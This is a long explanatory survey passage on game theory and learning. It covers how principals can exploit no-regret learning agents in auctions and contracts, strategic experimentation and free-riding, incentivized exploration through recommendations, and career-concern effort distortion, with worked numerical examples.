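- When the value is 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 a round in the first half and loses 1/2 a round in the second. The total reaches zero only at the end, so the buyer keeps bidding 1.
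- When the value is 1/4, bidding 1 gains 1/4 a round and then loses 3/4 a round. The buyer stops two thirds of the way through the game.

The seller earns 1/3 a round, a third more than with the best fixed price. The seller can take almost all of the buyer's value of 1/2 a round if there are more bids to choose from and the free and expensive periods line up correctly. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers.

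These auctions are unrealistic because they tempt the buyer to bid more than the item is worth. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still gain by lowering its minimum price during the game. In the example, this earns the seller 7/24 a round, or about 0.29.

A buyer with a value of 1/2 breaks even over the whole game, so it has no regret about bidding 1 instead of 0. But it would have gained 1/6 a round if it had stopped bidding 1 at the two-thirds point, as it does when its value is 1/4. Braverman and colleagues' improved algorithm guards against this mistake by also having low regret relative to behaving as it would have with any lower value. In the long run, the seller can do no better against this algorithm than the best fixed price.

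### Why ordinary regret is too weak

An agent can be exploited even if it has no private information. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows this with a game in which the leader and follower act at the same time. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, with 0.01 replacing a small quantity that the paper leaves as a variable.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
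|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants Bottom and Right, but a follower that expects Bottom plays Middle. The leader can get at most 0 by committing to a strategy, even a randomised one.

Against a mean-based follower, the leader can play Top for 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the next 5,000. By the halfway point, Left would have earned the follower a total of 50, Middle −5,000 and Right 0. Left's total then falls by 1 a round and drops below zero after 50 rounds. Middle's total rises by 1 a round but needs the whole second half to get back to zero. The follower therefore plays Right for about 4,950 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each of them, which averages 0.99 a round over the whole game.

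The follower ends with a total payoff of about 0, and playing any single action in every round would not have earned it more, so it has no ordinary regret. Its swap regret is about 4,950, because it would have earned that much more by playing Middle every time it played Right.

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run if the follower has low swap regret. If the follower sometimes played Right, for example, low swap regret means that Right was close to a best response to the leader's average play in those rounds, so the leader earned at most about the Stackelberg value in them. The same is true for every other action. A follower with two actions is safe with any no-regret algorithm, because its swap regret is at most the sum of its regrets about the two actions.

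No condition weaker than low swap regret protects a learner in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm that can have swap regret R, there is a game in which the leader gets R/2 more than its Stackelberg total.

With private information, however, even low swap regret does not always prevent exploitation. The buyer in the auction example has no swap regret at any of its three values, and the seller still exploits the buyer. At a value of 1/2, for example, the buyer always bids 1, and replacing those bids with 0 would gain it nothing.

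Facing several learners can also hurt the leader. With one no-regret follower, the leader can always approach the Stackelberg value, but *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two such followers in which the leader gets less than that value.

### Getting an agent to work unpaid

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, apply this to a principal that pays for results. A project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The agent has three options:

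| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The principal pays the agent a share of the value when the project succeeds. A share of 1/3 is just enough to induce moderate effort, and 2/3 is just enough to induce high effort. The principal earns 1/3 per round with either share, and no fixed share earns more.

Suppose the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 6,000 rounds of a 12,000-round game, and nothing after that. The table shows the agent's running totals, ignoring the small amount above 2/3.

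| After round | Average share so far | Total for no effort | Total for moderate effort | Total for high effort | Agent's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2/3 | 0 | 500 | 500 | High |
| 6,000 | 2/3 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Moderate |
| 9,000 | 4/9 | 0 | 500 | −500 | Moderate |
| 12,000 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 | – |

Once the principal stops paying, the agent loses 1/2 per round from high effort but only 1/6 from moderate effort, so it switches to moderate effort almost immediately. It then works unpaid until the end of the game, because moderate effort still has a higher total payoff than doing nothing.

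The principal earns 2,000 in the first half and 3,000 in the second, an average of 5/12 a round over the whole game. The agent gains 1,000 and then loses it. Its ordinary regret is zero, but its swap regret is 1,000, because it would have earned that much more by doing nothing in every round where it made a moderate effort.

| Contract | Principal | Agent | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
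| Fixed share of 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2/3, then nothing | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

So whether the trick reduces welfare depends on which fixed contract the principal would have used instead.

This works only if the agent ignores the contract currently on offer. The greedy learner in the game with payments for arms would return to its favourite arm as soon as the payments stopped. Guruganesh and colleagues describe agents who find it harder to understand their incentives, such as a new employee who has to learn over time what the team rewards.

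### Why the best plan is a sudden stop

Guruganesh and colleagues call this plan a free-fall contract, because the agent drops through its options once the principal stops paying. They prove that when the principal pays a share of the value, some free-fall contract is the best plan against a mean-based agent.

The proof uses the fact that the agent's choice depends only on the average share so far. While the agent sticks to one action, the principal can replace varying shares with their average without changing the outcome. The principal also never gains by raising the agent's effort during the game, so the proof only needs to consider plans in which effort falls. If the principal still pays something while effort is falling, they can do at least as well by paying that money in an earlier round, where it keeps the agent at a higher effort for longer.

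In the best plan, the average share starts and ends at points where the agent is indifferent between two efforts, so the principal can find the plan by checking every pair of such points. In games with more than two outcomes, where the principal can change the payment for each outcome separately, free fall is not always best. A computer search found a case with four actions in which free fall earns at most 0.753 a round and another plan earns at least 0.764. Nobody had a general method for finding the best plan in such games when the paper appeared.

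### When both sides gain

A free-fall contract can also make the agent better off. Suppose the agent can now choose among four efforts:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.025 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Medium | 0.175 | 0.5 | 60% |
| High | 0.575 | 1 | 80% |

Under the best fixed share, 10%, the principal earns 0.225 a round and the agent earns nothing. The best free-fall contract pays the agent an 80% share for the first three quarters of the game and nothing after that. The agent makes a high effort while it is paid and a medium effort afterward. The principal averages 0.275 a round and the agent 0.125, so their total rises from 0.225 to 0.4.

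The principal would not pay 80% permanently, because that leaves it with only 0.2 a round. The generous start is worthwhile because the agent works unpaid at the end. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that with n actions, the free-fall contract can raise total welfare by a factor of order n and the agent's earnings by a factor of order log n. They also show that the effect persists under small changes to the payoffs.

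### Not knowing when the game will end

The principal has to know the length of the game to time the stop. In the example with three efforts, it has no advantage over the best fixed contract at round 6,000, but by round 12,000 it is 1,000 (25%) ahead.

If the game then continues, the agent will stop working unless the principal pays again. A share just above 1/3 keeps the agent at moderate effort, but the principal earns only as much as it would have under the fixed contract. Its lead over the fixed contract therefore stays at 1,000, which is 12.5% of the fixed contract's total earnings after 24,000 rounds and 2.5% after 120,000.

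Other plans may spread the gain better, but none can keep the principal a fixed percentage ahead forever. The principal gets ahead by letting the average share fall, and there is a limit to how far it can fall. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the longest possible game is γ times the shortest, the percentage lead the principal can guarantee at every possible end date shrinks at least as fast as 1/log γ. Some lead remains possible for any γ if free fall beats the best fixed contract when the end date is known. The agent doesn't need to know the length of the game, because some no-regret algorithms work without it.

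### How far from the Stackelberg value can the principal get?

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* puts numbers on both sides of the Stackelberg value, U*. Lin and Chen assume that the agent has no private information and that each of its actions is the clear best response to something the principal could do. Let Reg be the agent's ordinary regret over T rounds and SReg its swap regret. Up to constants, the principal's average payoff has these bounds:

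- Against any no-regret agent, the principal can guarantee at least U* − √(Reg/T).
- Against an agent with low swap regret, the principal can get at most U* + SReg/T.

The principal can secure the lower bound by repeating one strategy, and it needs to know only how large the agent's regret might be. The upper bound holds even if the principal knows the agent's algorithm and changes its strategy every round.

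If both kinds of regret are 100 over 10,000 rounds, the lower bound allows a loss of order 0.1 and the upper bound a gain of order 0.01. The bounds differ because a small mistake by the agent can reduce the principal's payoff a lot but can't raise it much.

Suppose the principal offers a share of 0.668 in the contract with three efforts. The agent then earns only 0.001 less from moderate effort than from high effort, but moderate effort halves the principal's earnings from 0.332 to 0.166. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 can make this mistake many times. As in the game with payments for arms, the square root arises because the principal must balance overpayment against such mistakes.

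Now suppose the principal offers only 0.5 and the agent makes a high effort anyway. The principal gets 0.5, which is 1/6 more than U*, and the agent loses 1/12. For every share between 1/3 and 2/3, the principal's gain is exactly twice the agent's loss. A similar limit holds in general, because the principal could have made the agent's choice a true best response by changing its own strategy slightly. The principal therefore can't gain much more from a small mistake by the agent than it would have given up by making that change. So its total gain is at most proportional to the agent's swap regret.

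The constants depend on G, the margin by which the principal can make any given action the best one for the agent. In a Stackelberg game with payoffs between −1 and 1, G = 0.1 and regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, the formulas allow a loss of up to 0.4 and a gain of up to 0.02. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* also warns that the leader's advantage over a follower with low swap regret can take a very long time to disappear.

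Lin and Chen find that a principal with private information, such as the drug company that designs trials for a regulator, can't use it to beat U* against an agent with low swap regret. The principal can sometimes beat U* against a mean-based agent. In their example, the principal uses a different signal for each of two states and swaps the signals' meanings halfway through the game. It earns about 1/2 per round, although U* is 0.

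### An agent that trains the principal

A learning principal is vulnerable too. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give this example, with the leader's average reward first:

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The follower's best response to both a1 and a2 is b1. A leader that knows this plays a1, which gives the leader 0.3 and the follower 0.1. But the follower much prefers a2 with b1, so it answers a1 with b2 and a2 with b1. A leader that learns from its own rewards finds that a1 gives it 0.1 and a2 gives it 0.2, so it settles on a2.

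The follower loses very little by doing this. If the leader tries a1 500 times in 10,000 rounds, the follower gives up 0.05 each time, or 25 in total. In the other 9,500 rounds it gains 0.9 a round, or 8,550. Its ordinary regret is low, so it looks like any other good learner. The leader's regret is also low, and even its policy regret is low if the follower would have answered a1 with b2 throughout.

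The manipulation works because the leader gives up on a1. If the leader played a1 in all 10,000 rounds, the follower would lose 500 by answering with b2, and a follower with low regret could not keep doing that. But the leader would have to know in advance to keep playing a1.

A follower that knows both sides' rewards can find its best manipulation as follows:

1. It picks the outcome it likes best, which consists of a leader action and a response.
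2. It plans to give that response to that action, and to answer every other action with whatever is worst for the leader.
3. If the leader would then prefer the chosen action, the follower uses this plan. Otherwise, it moves on to its next favourite outcome.

In the long run, the follower never does worse this way than in the Stackelberg outcome. Yu and Chen prove that the follower can also learn the plan during the game if it sees noisy samples of the leader's rewards. Against a leader that uses a version of UCB with extra exploration, the number of rounds in which the follower departs from its best plan grows only like log T. In simulations with five actions on each side, manipulation raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22 when it knew the rewards and by about 0.3 when it had to learn them.

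Yu and Chen say that a follower that sees only its own rewards should give its best response, because it doesn't know how to manipulate the leader. This seems too strong, since a patient follower could try different responses and learn something about the leader's rewards from which actions the leader abandons.

The leader in this game never suspects anything, unlike the players in economists' equilibrium models, who expect each other to distort what they do.

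### Reacting slowly as a defence

If the principal waits before using what it has learned, the agent has less reason to hold out for better offers. *Learning to Lead* uses this idea against an agent that knows everything about the game, including the principal's algorithm, but cares less about the future than the principal does. The agent values a reward one round later at γ times its full value, where γ is below 1.

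In the earlier example, the agent would accept 0.2 for arm B but holds out for 0.45. If refusing an offer of 0.3 once secured the higher payment forever, the refusal would cost the agent 0.1 now. When γ is 0.9 and the principal reacts immediately, the extra 0.25 a round is worth 2.25 to the agent today, so it refuses. When the principal waits 30 rounds before reacting, the extra payments are worth only about 0.095, so the agent does better to accept.

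In general, if rewards lie between −B and B and the principal waits ℓ rounds, the agent will not give up more than

2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

in the current round to influence later ones. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, a delay of 73 rounds brings this below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, it takes 986 rounds. An agent as patient as the principal has a γ of 1, and no delay is long enough.

In the full model, the agent has a private type, such as its current needs, that is new in every round. The principal announces how it will act for each type the agent might report. The agent then reports a type, truthfully or not, and takes an action that the principal can't see. During a delay, the principal either repeats its last policy or acts at random.

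The principal learns the agent's preferences by offering policies under which different preferences lead to different reports, and narrowing the possibilities as in a binary search. Since the agent's type changes from round to round, the principal also has to work out which estimates belong to the same type. The number of rounds this takes grows only as a power of log T.

Among the policies that would make honest reports best for the agent even if the principal's estimates were slightly wrong, the principal then picks the one that might earn it the most. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with a principal that knows all the rewards and faces an agent that cares only about the current round.

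A delay cannot prevent lies that barely reduce the agent's payoff, so the principal needs this safety margin. *Learning to Lead* also assumes that only the principal is learning. If the agent also learned, the principal would have to distinguish the agent's mistakes from its lies.

### Choosing an algorithm is also a game

If the principal adapts its plan to the agent's algorithm, the agent should choose its algorithm with this in mind. Braverman and colleagues asked whether a buyer could ever benefit from using an algorithm that the seller can exploit. Guruganesh and colleagues show that, with contracts, an agent can benefit from using an algorithm that the principal can exploit.

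The table shows the agent's average earnings per round when the principal plays its best plan against each kind of algorithm. The protective algorithm is Braverman and colleagues' improved algorithm in the auction and an algorithm with low swap regret in the contracts.

| Game | Protective algorithm | Mean-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Auction with three values | 0, 1/8 or 1/4, depending on which of three equally profitable prices the seller picks | Almost 0 |
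| Contract with three efforts | 0 or 1/6, depending on which of two equally profitable shares the principal picks | 0 |
| Contract with four efforts | 0 | 0.125 |

So neither algorithm is always the better choice. Guruganesh and colleagues explain that low swap regret rules out some patterns of play that low ordinary regret allows, including some that are better for both players.

The agent gets this benefit only if the principal believes the agent will stick to its algorithm. In a 10,000-round game with four efforts, the agent works unpaid for the last 2,500 rounds and loses about 440 by doing so. It would prefer to stop working when the pay stops, but a principal that expected this would offer a fixed share of 10% from the start, and the agent would lose the 1,250 it makes over the whole game.

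The leader in Yu and Chen's example also benefits from commitment. If it can convince the follower that it will always play a1, the follower's best choice is b1 and the leader gets 0.3. If the follower knows that the leader will keep learning, the follower can limit the leader to 0.2.

In all these comparisons, one side plans while the other follows a fixed algorithm. Guruganesh and colleagues leave open how the players' earnings and total welfare change when both sides learn.

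## Why do self-interested players explore too little, and what does it cost to hire someone to explore?

Self-interested players explore too little because each one bears the full cost of trying something uncertain, while everyone learns from the result. A principal can hire someone to explore, but it must pay that person enough to keep them from misusing the project's funds, so it often abandons good projects too early.

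These results come from economists' equilibrium models. The players start with the same beliefs (a common prior) and update them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Each player foresees how the others will behave and chooses its best strategy in response, rather than following a fixed learning algorithm that the other side can exploit. Economists judge the outcome by expected payoffs, with later payoffs discounted, instead of by regret.

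### Information as a public good

If one oil company drills in a new area and its rivals can see what it finds, they learn as much as it does without paying for the well. Information like this is a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for the others.

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, study several players who face the same two-armed bandit and learn from each other's experiments. They find two opposing effects. Players free-ride, exploring less because they can learn from others. But they also encourage each other, because a player may explore more today so that others' exploration produces useful information sooner.

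Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solve a simpler version. One of their examples is a group of health authorities choosing between an established drug and a new one. The established drug is the safe arm, which yields s a year. The new drug is the risky arm, which is either good or bad for everyone. A bad one yields nothing. A good one yields payoffs at random times, λ times a year on average, and these average g a year in total, which is more than s.

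The players see each other's choices and results. The first success proves that the risky arm is good, and everyone then uses it permanently. Until then, the lack of success makes everyone more pessimistic. If p is the probability that the arm is good and K players are trying it, p falls at a rate of Kλp(1 − p).

Suppose the safe arm pays 1 a year, a good risky arm pays 2 a year, and both the success rate λ and the discount rate r are 1 a year. Only the ratio r/λ affects when to stop, so this very high discount rate gives the same answers as a rate of 10% with one success every ten years.

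At belief p, the risky arm pays 2p a year on average, so if p is below 1/2, trying it costs 1 − 2p a year in lost income. Trying it also brings a success with probability p per year. A success raises the player's income from 1 to 2 forever, which is worth 1 today at this discount rate. A lone player should therefore stop when the expected gain, p, falls to the cost, 1 − 2p, at p = 1/3. In a team of two, a success is worth 1 to each player, so the team should continue until 2p = 1 − 2p, at p = 1/4.

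Keller and colleagues give the general cutoff for a team of N, where ρ is the ratio r/λ:

p*(N) = ρs / [(ρ + N)(g − s) + ρs]

With the numbers above, this is 1/(N + 2), so a team of ten should continue until the belief drops to 1/12.

The difference matters most when the risky arm is good. From an initial belief of 1/2, a lone player gives up after about 0.69 years and has a 50% chance of abandoning a good arm. A team of two gives up after 1.1 years of trying in total, or 0.55 years each, and has a one-in-three chance of abandoning a good arm.

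### What free-riding costs

Two self-interested players who follow the same strategy stop exploring at 1/3, just as each would alone. Keller and colleagues prove that this is true for any number of players in the symmetric equilibrium, so ten players together explore no more than one. The table shows each player's average discounted income per year, calculated from Keller and colleagues' formulas.

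| Belief that the risky arm is good | One player alone | Two self-interested players | Team of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1.012 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1.030 |
| 0.40 | 1.025 | 1.027 | 1.083 |
| 0.45 | 1.068 | 1.079 | 1.134 |

When the belief is between 1/4 and 1/3, the self-interested players have stopped exploring, and each loses up to 3% of its income compared with the team. They lose more at 0.40, where they still explore, but very slowly. Each player would rather watch if the other explored full-time, but would rather explore if the other did nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each therefore puts only 14% of its resources into the risky arm at 0.40, while a team would put in everything. At that belief, a partner is worth only 0.002 a year, compared with 0.058 in a team. The share put into the risky arm shrinks towards zero as the belief falls towards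 1/3.

The players can do better than in the symmetric equilibrium by taking turns exploring. In one such equilibrium, one player explores full-time at 0.40 and earns 1.025, while the other watches and earns 1.088. The average is 1.056, about halfway between the symmetric equilibrium payoff and the efficient team's payoff per player. But the watcher earns more than a member of an efficient team, so it has no incentive to help explore.

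Keller and colleagues find that sharing the work more equally raises the average further. If the players swap roles infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, they can keep exploring until their belief falls almost to the team's cutoff of 1/4. This works because no player has a last turn, and if a player skips a turn, the belief stays too high for the other to take over. Even then, only one player explores at a time near the end, so the players learn too slowly.

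Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect is absent here. A player who explores after the others have stopped can revive their interest only by having a success, and after one success that player already knows all it needs to. Keller and Rady (2010) show that the effect returns when a single success is not conclusive.

Players may also explore to encourage others when the risky arm produces bad news instead of good. The survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes a risky arm that, if bad, sometimes causes costly breakdowns. As long as nothing breaks down, the players become more optimistic. A player that would stop if it were alone may therefore keep exploring to make the others optimistic enough to join in.

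In most of these models, the equilibria studied are those in which players react only to the current belief, so they cannot punish someone for having explored too little. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that when players can also react to past behaviour, fully efficient equilibria exist in the bad-news models and in Bolton and Harris's model, though not for all parameters in the good-news models. Free-riding therefore depends partly on whether players can react to each other's past behaviour.

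### Paying someone who can pocket the money

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) studies an investor (the principal) who pays an entrepreneur (the agent) to find out whether a project works. The agent has an idea but no money, and can spend the investor's funds on research or on personal consumption. The paper extends Bergemann and Hege's 1998 work on venture capital.

A success is worth R. If the project is good, research costing c produces one success on average, and if it is bad, research never succeeds. When the probability that the project is good is p, research is worth continuing as long as pR is at least c. With R = 10 and c = 1, it is efficient to stop when p falls to 10%.

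In equilibrium, funding stops at 20%. The investor needs an expected return of at least c to cover the cost, and the agent needs an expected reward of at least c because it could keep the money instead. The project's expected payoff, pR, must therefore be at least 2c.

If the initial belief is 50%, the efficient policy abandons one in nine good projects, while this one abandons one in four. When funding stops, continuing until the belief falls to 10% would still be worth about 0.35 on average, ignoring discounting.

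Diverting the money also makes the two sides' beliefs differ. Suppose both think that the project has a 50% chance of being good, and that a good project succeeds in 20% of the rounds in which the agent does the research. If the agent secretly keeps one round's money, the investor sees no success, thinks the research failed, and lowers its estimate to 44%. The agent knows it did no research, so its estimate stays at 50%.

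The investor is now too pessimistic, so it will demand a larger share of any success. But the agent values its future shares 12.5% more highly than it would after a real failure, since 50% is 12.5% more than 44.4%. The agent gives up this advantage by doing the research honestly, so the contract has to compensate it with what Bergemann and Hege call a learning rent.

An investor who can see the diversion need not do better than one who cannot. Bergemann and Hege compare the two cases, assuming that even an investor who sees the diversion cannot prove it in court. This investor knows that nothing has been learned, so the project looks as promising as before and is still worth funding. The agent can therefore ask for money repeatedly. The investor's only defence is to release the money more slowly, which leaves the agent less to gain from dragging out the project. As the belief approaches 20%,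 funding becomes very slow.

An investor who cannot see the agent divert funds becomes more pessimistic after every round without a success, whatever the agent did. The agent therefore knows that the money will run out and has less reason to delay. Bergemann and Hege prove that the benefit of this weaker incentive to delay always outweighs the learning rent. Funding is therefore faster at every belief when the investor cannot see the diversion, although it stops when the belief falls to 20% in both cases.

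These results assume that the two sides agree terms one round at a time. With a long-term contract, the investor can make a profit in some rounds and use it to subsidise others. For projects with high enough returns, this lets funding continue past the usual stopping point when diversion is hidden.

### Why future rounds make today's work more expensive

Success ends the agent's job, since there is nothing left to explore. Suppose both sides know the project is good, each round of work succeeds half the time, and the agent can pocket 1 instead of working. In the last round, a bonus of 2 for success is just enough to get the agent to work.

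One round earlier, the bonus has to rise to 3, because the agent expects to earn 1 in the last round if the project is still unfinished, and working now gives it a 50% chance of losing that. With n rounds left, the bonus has to be n + 1, so a ten-round project needs a bonus of 11 in the first round.

Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, call this a dynamic agency cost. In their model, the agent also acts in secret, and the principal cannot commit to future actions. They find that the principal may deliberately delay funding, because a less attractive future makes the agent cheaper to motivate today.

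Hörner and Samuelson also study equilibria in which behaviour can depend on more of the game's history, and find that these can make both sides better off. In the efficient ones, the agent works as much as possible at the start, when work is most valuable, and the players then switch to the worst available equilibrium for the rest of the game. The switch wastes some of the project's remaining value, but it gives the agent less reason to put off working.

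### What if the principal can commit?

In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), the principal can commit to a contract for the whole project, and the agent can make payments to the principal. Hidden effort alone then causes no inefficiency, because the principal can sell the project to the agent for its full expected value. The agent then keeps the proceeds of any success, so it explores for the efficient length of time.

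The agent may also know its own ability, meaning its chance of success in each round if the project is good. If the principal doesn't know the agent's ability but can see its effort, the principal can pay exactly the agent's cost for each round of work. This also leads to efficient exploration, and the principal keeps the whole gain.

The trouble starts when the principal can see neither effort nor ability. Suppose a success is worth 1, each round of work costs the agent 0.1, and the project has an 80% chance of being good. An agent with a 15% chance of success per round should try for up to five rounds, and one with a 20% chance for up to seven. (More ability does not always mean more rounds. An agent with a 90% chance should stop after two, because two failures are strong evidence that the project is bad.)

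If neither side discounts the future, an optimal contract for the less able agent gives it an upfront payment and charges it a penalty if the project hasn't succeeded by the deadline. The more able agent would be less likely to pay the penalty if it took this contract. To stop it from taking the contract, the principal has to offer it an equally large profit under its own. The table uses the formulas of Halac and colleagues to show the effect of the deadline when a quarter of agents are more able.

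| Deadline for the less able agent | Value of its work | Profit the more able agent must get | Principal's average gain from offering this contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| 2 rounds | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| 3 rounds | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| 4 rounds | 0.047 | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| 5 rounds (efficient) | 0.048 | 0.119 | 0.006 |

The principal does best to stop the less able agent after three rounds, because the last two would add only 0.005 to the value of that agent's work but raise the more able agent's profit by 0.035. Halac and colleagues prove that the more able agent always explores for the efficient length of time, while the less able one may stop too early.

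A better pool of agents can therefore produce fewer successes. If half the agents were more able, the principal would lose money on every deadline in the table, so it would not hire the less able ones, and the average success rate would fall from 39% to 32%.

When both sides discount the future, the principal can pay the less able agent a bonus that rises over time. The agent becomes more pessimistic after each failure and needs a larger reward to keep working. But if the bonus rises too steeply, the agent will wait for the bigger bonus.

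### Steering people with information instead of money

A principal that cannot pay for exploration may still be able to recommend it. A navigation app, for example, learns how slow a road is only when someone drives along it, but each driver wants the fastest route today. In 2014, Kremer, Mansour and Perry modelled this as a game in which a new agent arrives every round, takes one action and never returns. The principal sees all past results and sends each agent a private recommendation.

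*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two arms. Each arm has a fixed reward that is unknown until someone tries that arm. Arm 1's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. Arm 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0.

The first agent takes arm 1. If the principal publishes the result, later agents try arm 2 only if arm 1 is worth less than 0.4. If arm 1 is worth 0.6, for example, they all take it, even though arm 2 has a 40% chance of giving each of them 1.

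The principal can get both arms explored by the third round if it keeps the result to itself:

1. It recommends arm 2 to the second agent if arm 1 is worth less than 0.8. This agent can infer only that arm 1 is worth between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average, which is the same as arm 2. The model assumes that agents follow the recommendation when two arms look equally good.
2. If arm 1 is worth 0.8 or more, the principal recommends arm 2 to the third agent instead. It also recommends arm 2 to the third agent if the second agent tried it and found that it was worth 1. The third agent cannot tell these cases apart, and the second is likely enough to make arm 2 the better choice on average.
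3. Everyone after that gets a recommendation for the better arm.

Later agents then earn 0.7 on average, compared with about 0.63 if the principal publishes everything. Early agents lose reward to make this possible. If arm 1 is worth 0.9, a third agent that takes arm 2 loses 0.5 in expectation, and would have refused if it had known arm 1's value.

### When agents know or believe different things

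This scheme assumes that the principal knows everything the agents know. Chakarov and colleagues change the example so that each agent has a 50% chance of privately seeing all the past results. If arm 1 is worth more than 0.4, an agent that has seen this will refuse to try arm 2. The principal can't tell which agents have seen the results, so it can't recommend arm 2 in a way that every agent would accept. If it may send only recommendations that everyone would follow, its regret grows linearly.

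The principal can still achieve sublinear regret in this example by sending messages that some agents may ignore. It needs only one agent that hasn't seen the results to try arm 2, which reveals what the arm is worth. Chakarov and colleagues assume only that agents avoid dominated actions, meaning those that, given what the agent knows, are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They also drop the common prior and let agents consider a set of possible priors.

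But the principal does not always have enough influence under these weaker assumptions. In some examples with private information, every policy has linear regret. In another, without a common prior, recommendations work if agents follow any reasonable advice, but no policy works if agents may choose any undominated action.

*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) allows agents to disagree about the rewards and doesn't require the principal to know what any of them believes. It uses algorithms with low swap regret, which means that switching from a recommended arm to another would have gained little on average over the rounds in which the algorithm recommended it. An agent that could be in any of those rounds therefore has little reason to ignore the recommendation.

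Suppose the algorithm's swap regret is 1,000 over a million rounds. If it recommends an arm 100,000 times, an agent equally likely to be in any round can gain at most 0.01 on average by refusing that arm. If it recommends the arm only 2,000 times, the agent could gain up to 0.5 on average, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that every agent gives each arm a reasonable chance of being the best, and that agents expect average rewards to change only slowly.

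The agents must also be unsure of their place in the queue, because an agent that knows it is first has an incentive to ignore the advice and take the arm it already thinks is best. They may know their place roughly, but in a game of T rounds their uncertainty must span somewhat more than √T rounds.

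## Why do people distort their effort when someone is learning from it?

People distort their effort when the results will affect their future pay or workload. They may work harder if good results make them look able, or hold back if good results make the job look easy and could lead to tougher terms. In the models below, the distortion remains even though the principal foresees it and is not fooled.

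### Working to impress employers

The economist Bengt Holmström published the best-known model of career concerns in 1982. Neither a manager (the agent) nor the employers competing to hire it know how able it is. In each round, it produces

output = ability + effort + noise

Employers see the output but not the effort. They pay in advance, and competition pushes the wage up to the output they expect.

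Suppose there are two rounds, and the initial uncertainty about ability has the same variance as the noise. Employers then attribute half of any surprise in output to ability. An extra unit of output in round 1 raises their estimate, and so the next wage, by 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 0.45 to the manager today. If effort a costs a²/2, its marginal cost is a, so the manager chooses an effort of 0.45. The efficient effort is 1, where an extra unit costs as much as it produces. In round 2 the manager makes no effort, because no later wage depends on output.

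Employers expect the manager's effort to add 0.45 to output and subtract that amount before judging ability, so the effort doesn't improve the manager's reputation on average. But if the manager made no effort, output would be 0.45 lower and employers would rate the manager's ability 0.225 lower. The manager would save 0.10 in effort but lose 0.20 in discounted wages.

*Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects a formula in the 1999 reprint of Holmström's paper. The printed formula starts summing future benefits one round too early, so it includes an effect on the current wage, which the employer has already paid. In the two-round example, this mistake would raise the calculated effort from 0.45 to 1.45.

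The corrected formula also shows how effort changes over a career with no fixed end. If ability never changes, employers at the start of round s give each past result a weight of 1/s. The manager's effort in round t is then

a(t) = 0.9/(t + 1) + 0.9²/(t + 2) + 0.9³/(t + 3) + …

| Round | Effort (efficient level: 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 |

The manager works too hard at first, because an early result affects every later wage. Later, the manager works too little, because employers have mostly formed their opinion by then.

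Effort doesn't fade away if ability keeps changing. Suppose ability shifts at random each round, and the variance of these shifts is half that of the noise. Employers' uncertainty then settles at a level where they still attribute half of each surprise to ability, and effort settles at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The surplus each round, which is output from effort minus the cost of that effort, is 97% of the efficient level.

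### When good results raise the demands

A salesperson who beats this year's quota may get a higher one next year. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval describe the ratchet effect as workers restricting their output because they expect firms to respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay.

In the classical version, the agent already knows its type, such as its productivity, and hides it. Suppose a worker's cost of doing a job is either 1 or 3, and only the worker knows which. The job is worth 5 to the firm, which makes a new offer in each of three rounds.

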